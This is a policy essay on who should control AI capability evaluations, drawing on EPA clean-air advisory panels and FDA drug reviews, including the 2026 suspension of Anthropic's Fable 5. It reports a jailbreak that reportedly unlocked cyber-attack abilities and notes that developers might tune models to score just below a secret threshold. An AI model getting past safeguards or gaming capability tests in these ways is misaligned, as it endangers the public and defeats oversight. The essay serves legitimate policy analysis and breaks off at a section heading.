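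The ruling changes little for the American centre, which is already part of a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. But the reasoning applies better to some parts of an evaluation than to others. Winning an election gives a president a good claim to decide which dangers the centre tests for and how much risk the country accepts, but no special insight into whether Kimi K3 reached step 17 or step 20 of a simulated attack.

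Elections are also a weak check on decisions this small. Americans choose a president every four years based on the economy, immigration and much else, so few will vote on how the government treats a borderline score. President Trump cannot run again, although voters can still punish his party. Supporters can reply that a weak check is better than none, and that journalists and members of Congress at least know whom to question.

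### Experts with interests of their own

President Trump made the case against unsupervised experts in Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (May 2025). He blamed federal agencies for part of the public's loss of trust in science and gave several examples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had accepted a teachers' union's edits to its guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic. The National Marine Fisheries Service had based an opinion about lobster fishing on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that it believed was "very likely" wrong. An appeals court overturned the opinion.

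The whale case supports his side well. Officials who would rather harm a fishery than risk losing a species can say so, and fishermen can argue with them. By putting that preference into the population estimate, the agency made a policy choice look like a scientific finding, as Wagner had accused regulators of doing with toxic chemicals. But both agencies already answered to an elected president at the time. The examples show that experts can hide policy choices in their findings or listen to an interest group, and that presidential control doesn't reliably stop them.

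Metrologists would support much of the order. It requires agencies to make their science reproducible, submit it to unbiased peer review, and document how uncertainty carries through their calculations. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind findings that will clearly affect important policies or private decisions.

The order also contains a policy choice. Agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. This general inference guideline favors avoiding false alarms. An AI evaluator might remove every limit on a model's computing budget to find out the worst a well-funded attacker could do. Whether that is overly precautionary depends on how much the reader fears such an attacker.

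A political appointee may decide whether the order has been violated, because each agency head must put a senior appointee in charge of alleged violations. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and can refer staff for discipline if they have also broken agency policies. The appointee "may consult" scientists when designing this process but doesn't have to. Supporters would say this is the purpose of the order, since someone the president can dismiss now answers for the agency's science. The risk is that an appointee who dislikes a result can treat it as a violation. The order's openness requirements would help outsiders catch this, but they apply to national security work only if the agency head chooses.

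### Money and attention

Supporters also argue on practical grounds that if the body is close to the White House, officials who need its results will protect its budget and companies will respond to its requests. Some people made a similar prediction when they heard that the American centre was reporting informally to a White House office.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether presidential attention brings evaluators more resources. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the June executive order on AI security gave agencies new work but no new money. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised that month to lend technical staff to government evaluators and supply computing power for their tests, after the government had forced two of the company's models offline. Such attention can evidently bring in resources, but in this case they come from a company whose models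 the government tests.

### Keeping results from attackers

The argument for secrecy is separate from the argument over who controls the laboratory, because some evaluation results would help attackers if published, whoever is in control. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026), otherwise a severe critic of the administration, accepts that classifying a cyber benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

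This is a strong reason to hide test questions and detailed results, but it does not show that elected officials should run the tests, since career staff at the NSA keep secrets under every president. Secrecy also weakens the democratic case for control by elected officials, because voters cannot hold a president responsible for a decision they never hear about.

In Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". A government could publish who makes the decision, how it treats uncertain scores and what chance of error it accepts without revealing any of the benchmark's tasks. Whether it should publish the exact threshold is less clear, because a developer who knew it might adjust a model to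 score just below it.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, comes close to putting the democratic position into practice, mainly through section 3.

Under section 3(a) of the order, the NSA director decides what level of cyber ability, measured by a classified benchmarking process, makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others from the Pentagon. NIST, the country's measurement institute, has a consulting role in section 3 as a whole, but the order does not name it among those to be consulted on the threshold, so it has no guaranteed say in where the threshold is set. Kratsios and McBride wanted this division of labour.

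Section 3(b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary access framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect its trade secrets. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The general public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the release to partners.

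Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. As worded in the Federal Register, this limit applies only to section 3, so it doesn't affect any power the government has under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The action against Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter that required a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access either version. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic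 could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

The government used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an "export".

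David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave users of Fable the abilities of a cyber weapon. The partner was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the government acted "reluctantly", as Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, about a narrow technique that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws.

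According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government published neither the letter nor the reasons for it. It also appears to have published no supporting measurement. The closest thing to one was a social media post by a member of Britain's AISI, who had written that his team was making progress towards a general jailbreak of Fable, but SiliconANGLE (2026) could not establish whether this had influenced Washington. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another motive, so the decision may also have rested on something that no safeguard test could settle.

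The most detailed public evidence came after the fact from Anthropic, which repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models. It found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that a security executive who had seen Amazon's research did not think it was geared towards attack.

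Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the comparison doesn't settle everything. A gap in a safeguard matters more when the model behind it is more capable. Haiku can produce the same demonstration, but nobody gains much by getting past its safeguards. The government needed to know how much further the technique could go with Fable, which required someone to try extending it.

Anthropic answered that the technique had reached only a "safety margin". Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin works like a guard band, so an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may still be within it. The company then trained a new filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more ordinary programming work. It also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that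 they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026) confirmed the next day that Fable was available again, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The order could be reasonable even if the evidence was weak. If officials thought a missed danger was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a 5% chance that Sacks was right would have been enough to justify acting. They could also reverse a quick decision in 18 days, which limits the harm if it was wrong. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes in its hostile account, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

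Without a stated rule, nobody can tell whether the government would treat another company the same way. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, objected that the technique also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that OpenAI faced no similar controls. The government might have had a good answer, such as Fable's greater underlying ability, but it did not publish one. It was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded to the order by celebrating his department's earlier decision to expel the company, which made a technical motive harder to believe.

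Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model broadly in July, after the government agreed. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to satisfy it. Voters would find it just as hard to judge whether the administration had done well.

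### Objections to the framework

The order has the NSA director set the threshold but leaves it to "the Federal Government" to determine whether a particular model meets it. This is vaguer than the Federation of American Scientists suggested when it objected to one official both setting and applying the standard. Hickok expects the director to make the final decision on each model, and nothing in the order prevents that.

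The Federation's proposal to use outside assessors would leave control by elected officials largely intact, because agencies would still make the final decision. The research centres it proposes using, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

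A supporter of presidential control could reply with Alexander Hamilton's warning, which the Supreme Court quoted in *Slaughter*, that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If a research centre scored a model and the NSA set the threshold, each could blame the other for a disaster. This risk is real, but publishing that the centre is responsible for the score and the NSA's director for the threshold would reduce it, because everyone would know whom to blame if either was wrong.

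Early access to a powerful model is valuable, but the order sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving access to its own party's national committee but not to the other party's. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would make such favouritism easier to spot.

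### The dispute over the records

On 4 August, administration officials previewed the finished framework for executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Mitchell reports that the public would not see it, and that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how it would work. The officials' defenders cited national security and said the document was still changing.

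Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In mid-September it narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. They included a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

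The government cited three exemptions for the framework, which cover classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The last is the most doubtful. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". The government can reply that it is still revising the framework, but NIST publishes drafts of guidance it is still revising.

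The refusal also fits poorly with Executive Order 14303, which bars staff from using the exemption for deliberations to withhold scientific models behind influential findings unless the agency head approves in writing. The refusal probably doesn't violate the order, because the framework is a procedure rather than a scientific model and agency heads can exempt national security work. But the administration withheld the rules for one of its most important uses of technical evidence after promising the public more openness about how it uses science.

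Defenders of the framework can give a better reply by pointing to Congress, whose members can demand classified briefings, hold hearings and cut budgets. Voters would then rely on their representatives to judge what the public cannot see, as they do with intelligence agencies. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Legislators could add both without revealing the benchmark. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) used the democratic argument against the administration, warning that it would probably lose the public's trust if it governed AI without accountability.

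### Three questions that divide the positions

The four positions make different predictions about what happens when a government changes or dislikes a result.

People who want a body that only measures expect its results to stay the same under different governments once the question is fixed. Critics of pure measurement expect this where evaluators follow a settled convention, but less often where they must make new judgements. Supporters of written rules think that making those judgements in advance would keep results stable. If results still change with each government, the case for making elected officials openly responsible for them is stronger.

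The two sides also disagree about whether a strong technical reputation deters interference or hides it. Astin's reputation helped the National Bureau of Standards resist a commerce secretary, but NIST's helped keep a suspect random-number generator in a federal standard for years. Supporters of elected control worry most about the second kind of case, where an official or outside interest gets what it wants by presenting it as a scientific finding. Those who want a separate laboratory worry more about officials who openly attack scientific findings.

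Finally, the two sides disagree about whether formal protections work. A government can write decision rules, require publication or limit the removal of officials, but the next government may repeal or ignore these protections. OSHA's cancer guidelines had been in place barely a year when new leaders began to reconsider them. Written rules and legal independence are worth having only if they make interference slower, harder or more visible.

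## Science advisers at the Environmental Protection Agency

Since the late 1970s, American law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep two panels of outside scientists. The panels advise the EPA administrator, a presidential appointee who makes the final decisions. Since 2006, administrators under four presidents have set or defended a limit on the same pollutant and have replaced the advisers more and more abruptly. This record gives a fair idea of which parts of a scientific judgement depend on who is in power.

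### What the law requires of each panel

Under *§ 7409* of the U.S. Code, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) reviews the national limits on six common air pollutants, and the science behind them, every five years and recommends any changes. The administrator then sets each limit at the level he or she judges necessary to protect public health, with "an adequate margin of safety". The administrator also appoints CASAC's seven members, who must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency.

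The EPA administrator may reject advice from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). But the administrator must publish reasons if a rule differs from that advice in any important respect, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). A court can send an air-quality limit back to the agency if the reasons are poor.

The Science Advisory Board covers everything EPA regulates but has less legal influence. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4365. Science Advisory Board*, EPA must show the board its proposed rules and the science behind them, and the board "may" comment. Congressional committees can also ask the board for advice. The law does not require the administrator to reply to the board. Neither panel's law gives members a fixed term or limits the administrator's power to dismiss them.

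The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when it sets air limits. Cost matters later, when states and EPA decide how to meet them. The rule is meant to keep economics out of the science, but an administrator who thinks a limit is too expensive cannot give that as a reason for rejecting it, and may be tempted to argue instead that the evidence of harm is weak. This would be an example of what Wagner called the science charade.

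### The limit on fine particles

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are specks less than 2.5 micrometres across, many of them from burning fuel. In EPA's reference method, a monitor draws air through a filter for 24 hours, and a laboratory weighs the filter before and after. People can agree on those weights even if they disagree about pollution policy. EPA averages the results over three years and compares the average with an annual limit in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

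Estimating the harm takes more interpretation. Epidemiologists compare death rates in places with different pollution levels and adjust for other differences, such as income. In 2017 Qian Di and colleagues at Harvard reported that among about 61 million Americans on Medicare, the death rate was 7.3% higher for each extra 10 micrograms. On that estimate, cutting the level from 12 to 9 would lower the death rate among people on Medicare by about 2%. The association also held below 12. Researchers have not found a level at which fine particles become harmless, so the evidence doesn't show where the limit should go.

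Administrators have usually started from the average pollution level in the studies that found harm, because the data there are plentiful and the evidence is strongest. These averages are measurements, but administrators choose the margin of safety when they decide how far below the averages, if at all, to set the limit.

| Decision | Average levels in the studies cited | CASAC's recommended range | Limit chosen | Court |
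|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, Bush | About 18 in the two main studies | 13 to 14 | 15 | Sent back in 2009 |
| 2012, Obama | Lowest was about 13 | 11 to 13 | 12 | Upheld in 2014 |
| 2020, Trump | 13.5 when averaged across studies | No agreement | 12 | Case paused since 2021 |
| 2024, Biden | Lowest was 9.3 | 8 to 10 (majority), 10 to 11 (minority) | 9 | Upheld in 2026 |

In 2006 the EPA administrator, Stephen Johnson, kept the annual limit on fine particles in the air at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, where the agency had set it in 1997. He reasoned that 15 was below the averages in the two long-term studies he relied on most. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee gave more weight to other studies that had found harm at lower levels, and all seven members wrote to tell him that 15 did not leave an adequate margin of safety. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit returned the limit to EPA because Johnson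 had not adequately explained how it would protect children and other vulnerable people. The court did not choose a number, and 15 stayed in force until a later administrator, Lisa Jackson, lowered it to 12 in 2012. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion upholding her decision.

In 2020, Andrew Wheeler kept the annual limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter, although EPA's career staff had concluded that the evidence called that limit into question. Members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) disagreed. Some stressed the uncertainty in the studies, while others pointed to findings of harm below 12. Wheeler averaged the mean pollution levels from the American studies, got 13.5, and noted that the limit was already lower. When Michael Regan reconsidered the limit under President Biden, CASAC's members all agreed that 12 was too high. Regan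 chose 9, just below the lowest mean in the main American studies.

Wheeler and Regan had different evidence and used different rules, and the difference in rules probably mattered more. To bring Wheeler's average down from 13.5 to 12, EPA would have needed more than half as many new studies as old ones, each with an average as low as 9.3. Under Regan's rule, one such study would have been enough. Jackson had used roughly the same rule as Regan in 2012, so Wheeler departed from a convention and Regan returned to it, though no regulation required either of them to follow it.

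As the air gets cleaner, new studies cover cleaner places and their averages fall, so an administrator who always sets the fine-particle limit just below the lowest average will keep lowering it. People who want cleaner air may welcome this, but the convention would lower the limit even if scientists' estimate of the harm at each level stayed the same.

### EPA against its own limit

In November 2025 EPA, now under Lee Zeldin, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the limit of 9. It argued that Regan's review was too narrow and wrongly ignored cost. In *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, Vargas (2026) describes this as part of a wider pattern of the administration asking courts to remove its predecessor's rules. If the court had agreed, EPA would not have had to propose a new limit, take public comments or defend its reasoning.

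The three judges refused unanimously in June 2026. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, whom President Reagan appointed, wrote that setting the limit "necessarily requires the exercise of policy judgment" and that the evidence allowed judgments other than Regan's. The court upheld Regan's judgment because he had explained it, including his reasons for disagreeing with Wheeler. The challengers did not claim that he had overlooked an important study.

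A month later a federal judge in California gave EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that exceed the limit, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). Jones (2026) reports in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* that EPA began the process in October while saying it did not think the limit should take effect. States and industry groups have asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

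The measurements are now also in dispute, because a common type of automatic monitor may read too high. States can ask EPA to exclude biased data, which could decide whether a county with readings near the limit of 9 meets it. This dispute has a technical remedy, unlike the one over the margin of safety, because engineers can run a filter sampler next to the monitor and compare the readings.

The ruling also made it easier for EPA to change the limit itself, because it established that EPA can revise a limit ahead of schedule without a full review. Brittany Pemberton of the law firm Bracewell (2026) thought this point was important for the current administration. Zeldin would still have to explain any departure from CASAC's advice, but by then he had appointed a new CASAC.

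### Grants, dismissals and an unofficial panel

In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory panels. He said that members of three panels had received $77 million in grants over three years and that advisers should not depend on the agency for money. A scientist may well hesitate to offend a funder, but Pruitt did not bar people who worked for companies that EPA regulates, and he exempted grant holders at state, local and tribal agencies. Because EPA awards most research grants competitively, his directive also excluded many leading researchers.

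Three courts ruled against EPA in 2020. In February, a district court in New York found that Pruitt had given no adequate reason for abandoning EPA's earlier view that ordinary ethics rules were enough. An appeals court in Boston then rejected EPA's argument that judges could not review the directive, and in April the D.C. Circuit reached a conclusion similar to the New York court's. EPA did not appeal the New York ruling, which ended the ban. But the rulings came too late to affect who advised Wheeler on fine particles, because CASAC had sent him its divided advice in December 2019.

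In July 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that EPA had skipped part of its own procedure when it appointed 20 members to the two panels in the 2018 fiscal year. Career staff are supposed to record which candidates they recommend and why, but the files for these appointments omitted the reasons. Ethics officials had also failed to sign about a quarter of the financial disclosure forms the auditors examined. Academics' share of the Science Advisory Board had fallen by 27 percentage points in little more than a year.

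CASAC's seven members cannot cover every speciality, so the committee had long relied on an extra panel of experts for each pollutant. Wheeler disbanded the panel on particles in October 2018. By April 2019, the Trump administration had appointed every member of CASAC. That month the committee told Wheeler that it lacked the necessary expertise and asked him to restore the panel or create a similar one. He instead appointed a dozen consultants, who answered questions in writing.

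Twenty members of the disbanded panel met anyway in October 2019, near Washington, with help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Led by Chris Frey, an environmental engineer, they recommended a limit between 8 and 10. The official committee considered nearly the same evidence that autumn and could not agree to change the existing limit of 12. The difference between the two groups' conclusions is the best evidence that the choice of advisers affected the advice.

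In 2022 CASAC's majority also recommended 8 to 10, but this was not independent confirmation, because the committee's new chair, Lianne Sheppard, had served on the unofficial panel. One of the two people who sat on CASAC in both rounds had supported 12 and then changed sides, which is a better sign that evidence mattered too. The D.C. Circuit cited this change when it upheld the limit of 9.

Regan went further than Pruitt or Wheeler. In March 2021 he dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and CASAC, saying he wanted to restore scientific integrity. Two of Trump's appointees returned to CASAC, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. The new Science Advisory Board had 47 members, six of whom had served on the old one (SEJ's *EPA Announces New Members Of Science Board After Firing Trump Appointees*). Two of the dismissed members,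 the statistician Stanley Young and CASAC's chair, Tony Cox, sued, arguing that the new panels were unbalanced and had no industry members. In 2022 a judge declined to suspend the panels' work.

In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, EPA dismissed both panels again. Michigan Public (2025) reported that members learned by email that EPA was "resetting" the panels, and EPA later said it wanted to reverse their politicisation under Biden. EPA had also used the word "reset" in 2021, under Regan.

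CASAC then had no members for more than a year. In March 2026 Zeldin brought back Cox as chair and added employees of a steel company and a chemical company, two state regulators, Young, and Brian Joondeph, an eye surgeon and political commentator. For 50 years administrators had given the physician's seat to specialists in fields such as lung and heart disease, according to a New York Times article excerpted by SEJ (2026). Joondeph meets the requirement for a physician but has much less relevant expertise. Academics usually make up most of CASAC, but Zeldin chose none (Reilly and Guillén, 2026, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*).

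Zeldin defended his choices by saying they would give a stronger voice to the states, which have to carry out the rules (EPA, *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory*, 2026). In *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee*, the National Association of Scholars praised Cox and Young, who both have ties to the group, and called Regan's dismissal of Young legally dubious.

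The new Science Advisory Board, which Zeldin announced in April, looks more conventional. It has 37 members, 21 of them academics and five from industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). Zeldin may have found more academics he liked for the larger board, but he also had less reason to control it, since he can ignore its advice without explaining why.

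### When Trump's appointees objected

By the end of 2019 the Trump administration had appointed most of the Science Advisory Board, including its chair, Michael Honeycutt, a toxicologist for the state of Texas. On New Year's Eve the board published draft reports criticising several of the administration's main proposals, and completed them over the following months.

One proposal removed federal protection from many wetlands, including some that connect to rivers only underground. The board said this conflicted with established science, which EPA had reviewed a few years earlier. Another proposal relaxed fuel-economy rules for cars. The government's model predicted that cheaper new cars would lead to fewer cars on the road overall, which made the change appear to save many lives. The board found this implausible, because people normally buy more of something when its price falls.

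A third proposal would have limited EPA's use of studies whose underlying data were not public. Epidemiologists often work with confidential medical records, so this could have affected studies like the Medicare one. The board concluded that EPA had not shown why the restriction was needed.

These objections had limited effect. The government announced the final wetlands rule in January 2020, before the board had finished its report. For the car rule, it changed some of the modelling and required small annual improvements in fuel economy instead of none. EPA adopted the data rule in January 2021. Federal judges threw out the data and wetlands rules later that year. They rejected the data rule because EPA had rushed it into force.

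An administration's own appointees can still reject a bad model, which weakens the idea that controlling appointments means controlling the advice. But the board did so on fairly technical points, where one answer was plainly wrong. The choice between 9 and 12 micrograms left advisers much more room to follow their own attitudes to risk, and administrators could pick members whose attitudes they already knew.

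### The scientists inside EPA

EPA's Office of Research and Development was mainly responsible for writing the reports on air limits that outside advisers comment on. Its scientists reviewed thousands of studies and summarised what they showed. In July 2025 Zeldin announced that he would close the office, which had about 1,500 staff. He planned to move some of them to a new science office reporting to him and others to the offices that write rules, and said this would tie research more closely to EPA's legal duties.

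The Red Book committee wanted scientists to work near regulators, but it assumed that an agency would keep enough of them. A smaller staff has to leave out some questions or rely more on what companies submit. Scientists who report to the officials writing a rule may also find it harder to publish an inconvenient conclusion like the one EPA's staff published about the limit of 12 under Wheeler.

Zeldin also punished open dissent. In July 2025 EPA put about 140 employees on leave for signing a letter criticizing the administration's treatment of science, and later fired some of them. Democrats in Congress call the firings illegal and accuse Zeldin of misleading them about the firings (Borst (2026), in *Democrats accuse Zeldin of misleading them over fired dissenters*). Whatever the courts decide, other staff now know they could lose their jobs for signing such a letter.

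Another panel has lost its members without any dismissals. The terms of EPA's advisers on children's health ended in February 2026, and Zeldin had not replaced them by the end of September, according to a letter from former members, *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children’s Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026).

### Control over advice and control over findings

Until 2025, administrators had considerable control over the advice they received but much less over the findings behind it. Wheeler could dismiss the particle specialists, but he could not stop them from reading the same journals and publishing their own recommendation. State agencies ran most of the monitors, and universities produced much of the research. Closing the research office gives an administrator more influence over how EPA summarises that evidence, though outsiders can still check the summary against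 the published studies.

AI evaluation bodies often produce the findings themselves. If a new government dismissed the American centre's staff, they would lose access to unreleased models. They could still test models with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K3, but they could not reconvene independently and repeat the rest of their work, as the EPA's dismissed air pollution advisers did. Controlling appointments therefore gives a government more control over findings in AI than it has in air pollution.

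AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the duty to explain, which helped Regan's limit survive. Executive Order 14409 does not require the NSA director to explain publicly why the cyber threshold departs from other officials' advice. A court would have trouble reviewing a classified threshold even if someone had the right to sue.

Congress could pass a law that required published reasons and allowed court review, but correction can be slow, as it was with the air limits. Six years passed between Johnson's decision to keep the limit at 15 and Jackson's decision to replace it, and the D.C. Circuit has never ruled on Wheeler's decision. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a court that took as long would usually be ruling on a model that few people still used.

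Legal force can also give administrations more reason to replace the advisers. *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Foley Hoag, suggests that administrations fight over CASAC perhaps because courts give its advice so much weight, and that judges may give it less if the dismissals continue. If Congress made an AI evaluation body's findings binding on the president or on companies, every new administration would have a stronger reason to replace the people who produce them.

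## Drug reviews at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence about a new drug and decides whether a company may sell it in the United States. A body that only measures would leave that decision to someone else, and the EPA's outside advisers can only make recommendations. Some people want a regulator like the FDA for AI, and the FDA's history gives some idea of how such a regulator would cope with political pressure. The agency's leaders, and the health secretaries above them, have overruled its scientists under presidents of both parties.

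### How a review works

Until 1962, a company had to show only that a drug was safe. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to show that their drugs work. A company needs "substantial evidence", which the law defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts conclude that the drug does what its label claims.

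The law doesn't specify how strong the statistical evidence must be. For decades the FDA usually asked for two trials, each with a result significant at the 5% level. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo in one trial, so its chance of passing two independent trials is about 1 in 1,600. Since 1997 the law has also let the FDA accept one good trial with supporting evidence. These conventions contain a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, but companies know them before starting their trials.

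Drug companies run their own trials and submit the data to the FDA, whereas most AI evaluators run the tests themselves. The agency's doctors, statisticians and toxicologists reanalyse the data and write reviews. The FDA may also ask an advisory committee of outside experts to vote in public, but it does not have to follow the vote. The heads of the offices that did the review normally sign the decision. According to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2005), their centre's director can overrule them, and the legal authority belongs to the health secretary, who delegates it.

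Senior officials seldom use that authority. Robert Califf, the commissioner under President Biden, said that by tradition career civil servants make "99.95%" of decisions about individual products, as quoted in CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*.

A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish its review file within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The file must record disagreements within the review team, and managers may not alter a scientific review once the reviewer has finished it. The law does not require a similar file when the FDA refuses a drug. Companies and others harmed by a decision can challenge it in court as arbitrary.

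### The case for an FDA for AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 for a new agency to license the most capable AI models. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* collects similar proposals. One is a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who describe licensing as a more preventative way to make companies comply with safety standards. They cite a 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance.

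The main argument for a licensing agency is that companies would have to produce evidence before anyone was harmed. Unlike the American and British evaluation bodies, the agency could require tests and refuse to license a model.

The written record would be useful even without a licence. AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), which summarises a discussion among former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, argues that FDA-style documentation would give regulators something to enforce after a model's release. It also warns that a regulator's funding can make it beholden to industry. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications.

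Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's system "approval regulation", which requires a minimum set of experiments and makes a licence depend on them. They doubt that a simple version would suit the most advanced AI. A drug is a fixed chemical that doctors give to a particular kind of patient, but a developer can change an AI model after release, other companies can build on it, and it may harm people who never used it. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of those harms.

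Critics also object to the delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to drugs of this type. If a false alarm can kill people too, it is harder to justify treating a missed danger as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. An agency that must approve every product faces this trade-off every time, and it tends to be blamed more for approving a drug that kills patients than for delaying one that would have saved them.

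### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared advisory votes from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later actions. Across 376 meetings, the agency went against the vote 22% of the time, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. It did so less often when the advisers largely agreed with each other. An earlier study of new drugs from 1997 to 2006 found disagreement in 28% of cases.

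The FDA was stricter than its advisers about new products but more lenient about products already on sale. RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree* reports that the agency did not follow 13 of 27 votes on safety measures, and that in 12 of those 13 cases it was less restrictive than the advisers wanted. An AI regulator might also find it harder to restrict a model that many people already use.

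*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found instead that the FDA approved drugs after a negative vote more often than it turned them down after a positive one. One likely reason is that the researchers followed each drug until November 2022, so companies had time to return with better evidence. But the FDA rarely consulted the advisers again before approving a drug they had voted against, and it used advisory committees less often over time.

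A newer study, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that the FDA's actions matched 75 of 88 committee recommendations (85%). Half of the voters were temporary members, so an agency that wanted a particular answer might try to get it through its choice of those members. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's action in 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, but chance could easily explain the difference.

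These studies make it hard to treat every rejected recommendation as political interference. FDA scientists disagree with outside scientists fairly often, and Zhang and colleagues found no link between these disagreements and media coverage. Cases in which FDA leaders overrule the agency's own reviewers are more informative, especially when the leaders also depart from the agency's usual practice.

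### Plan B

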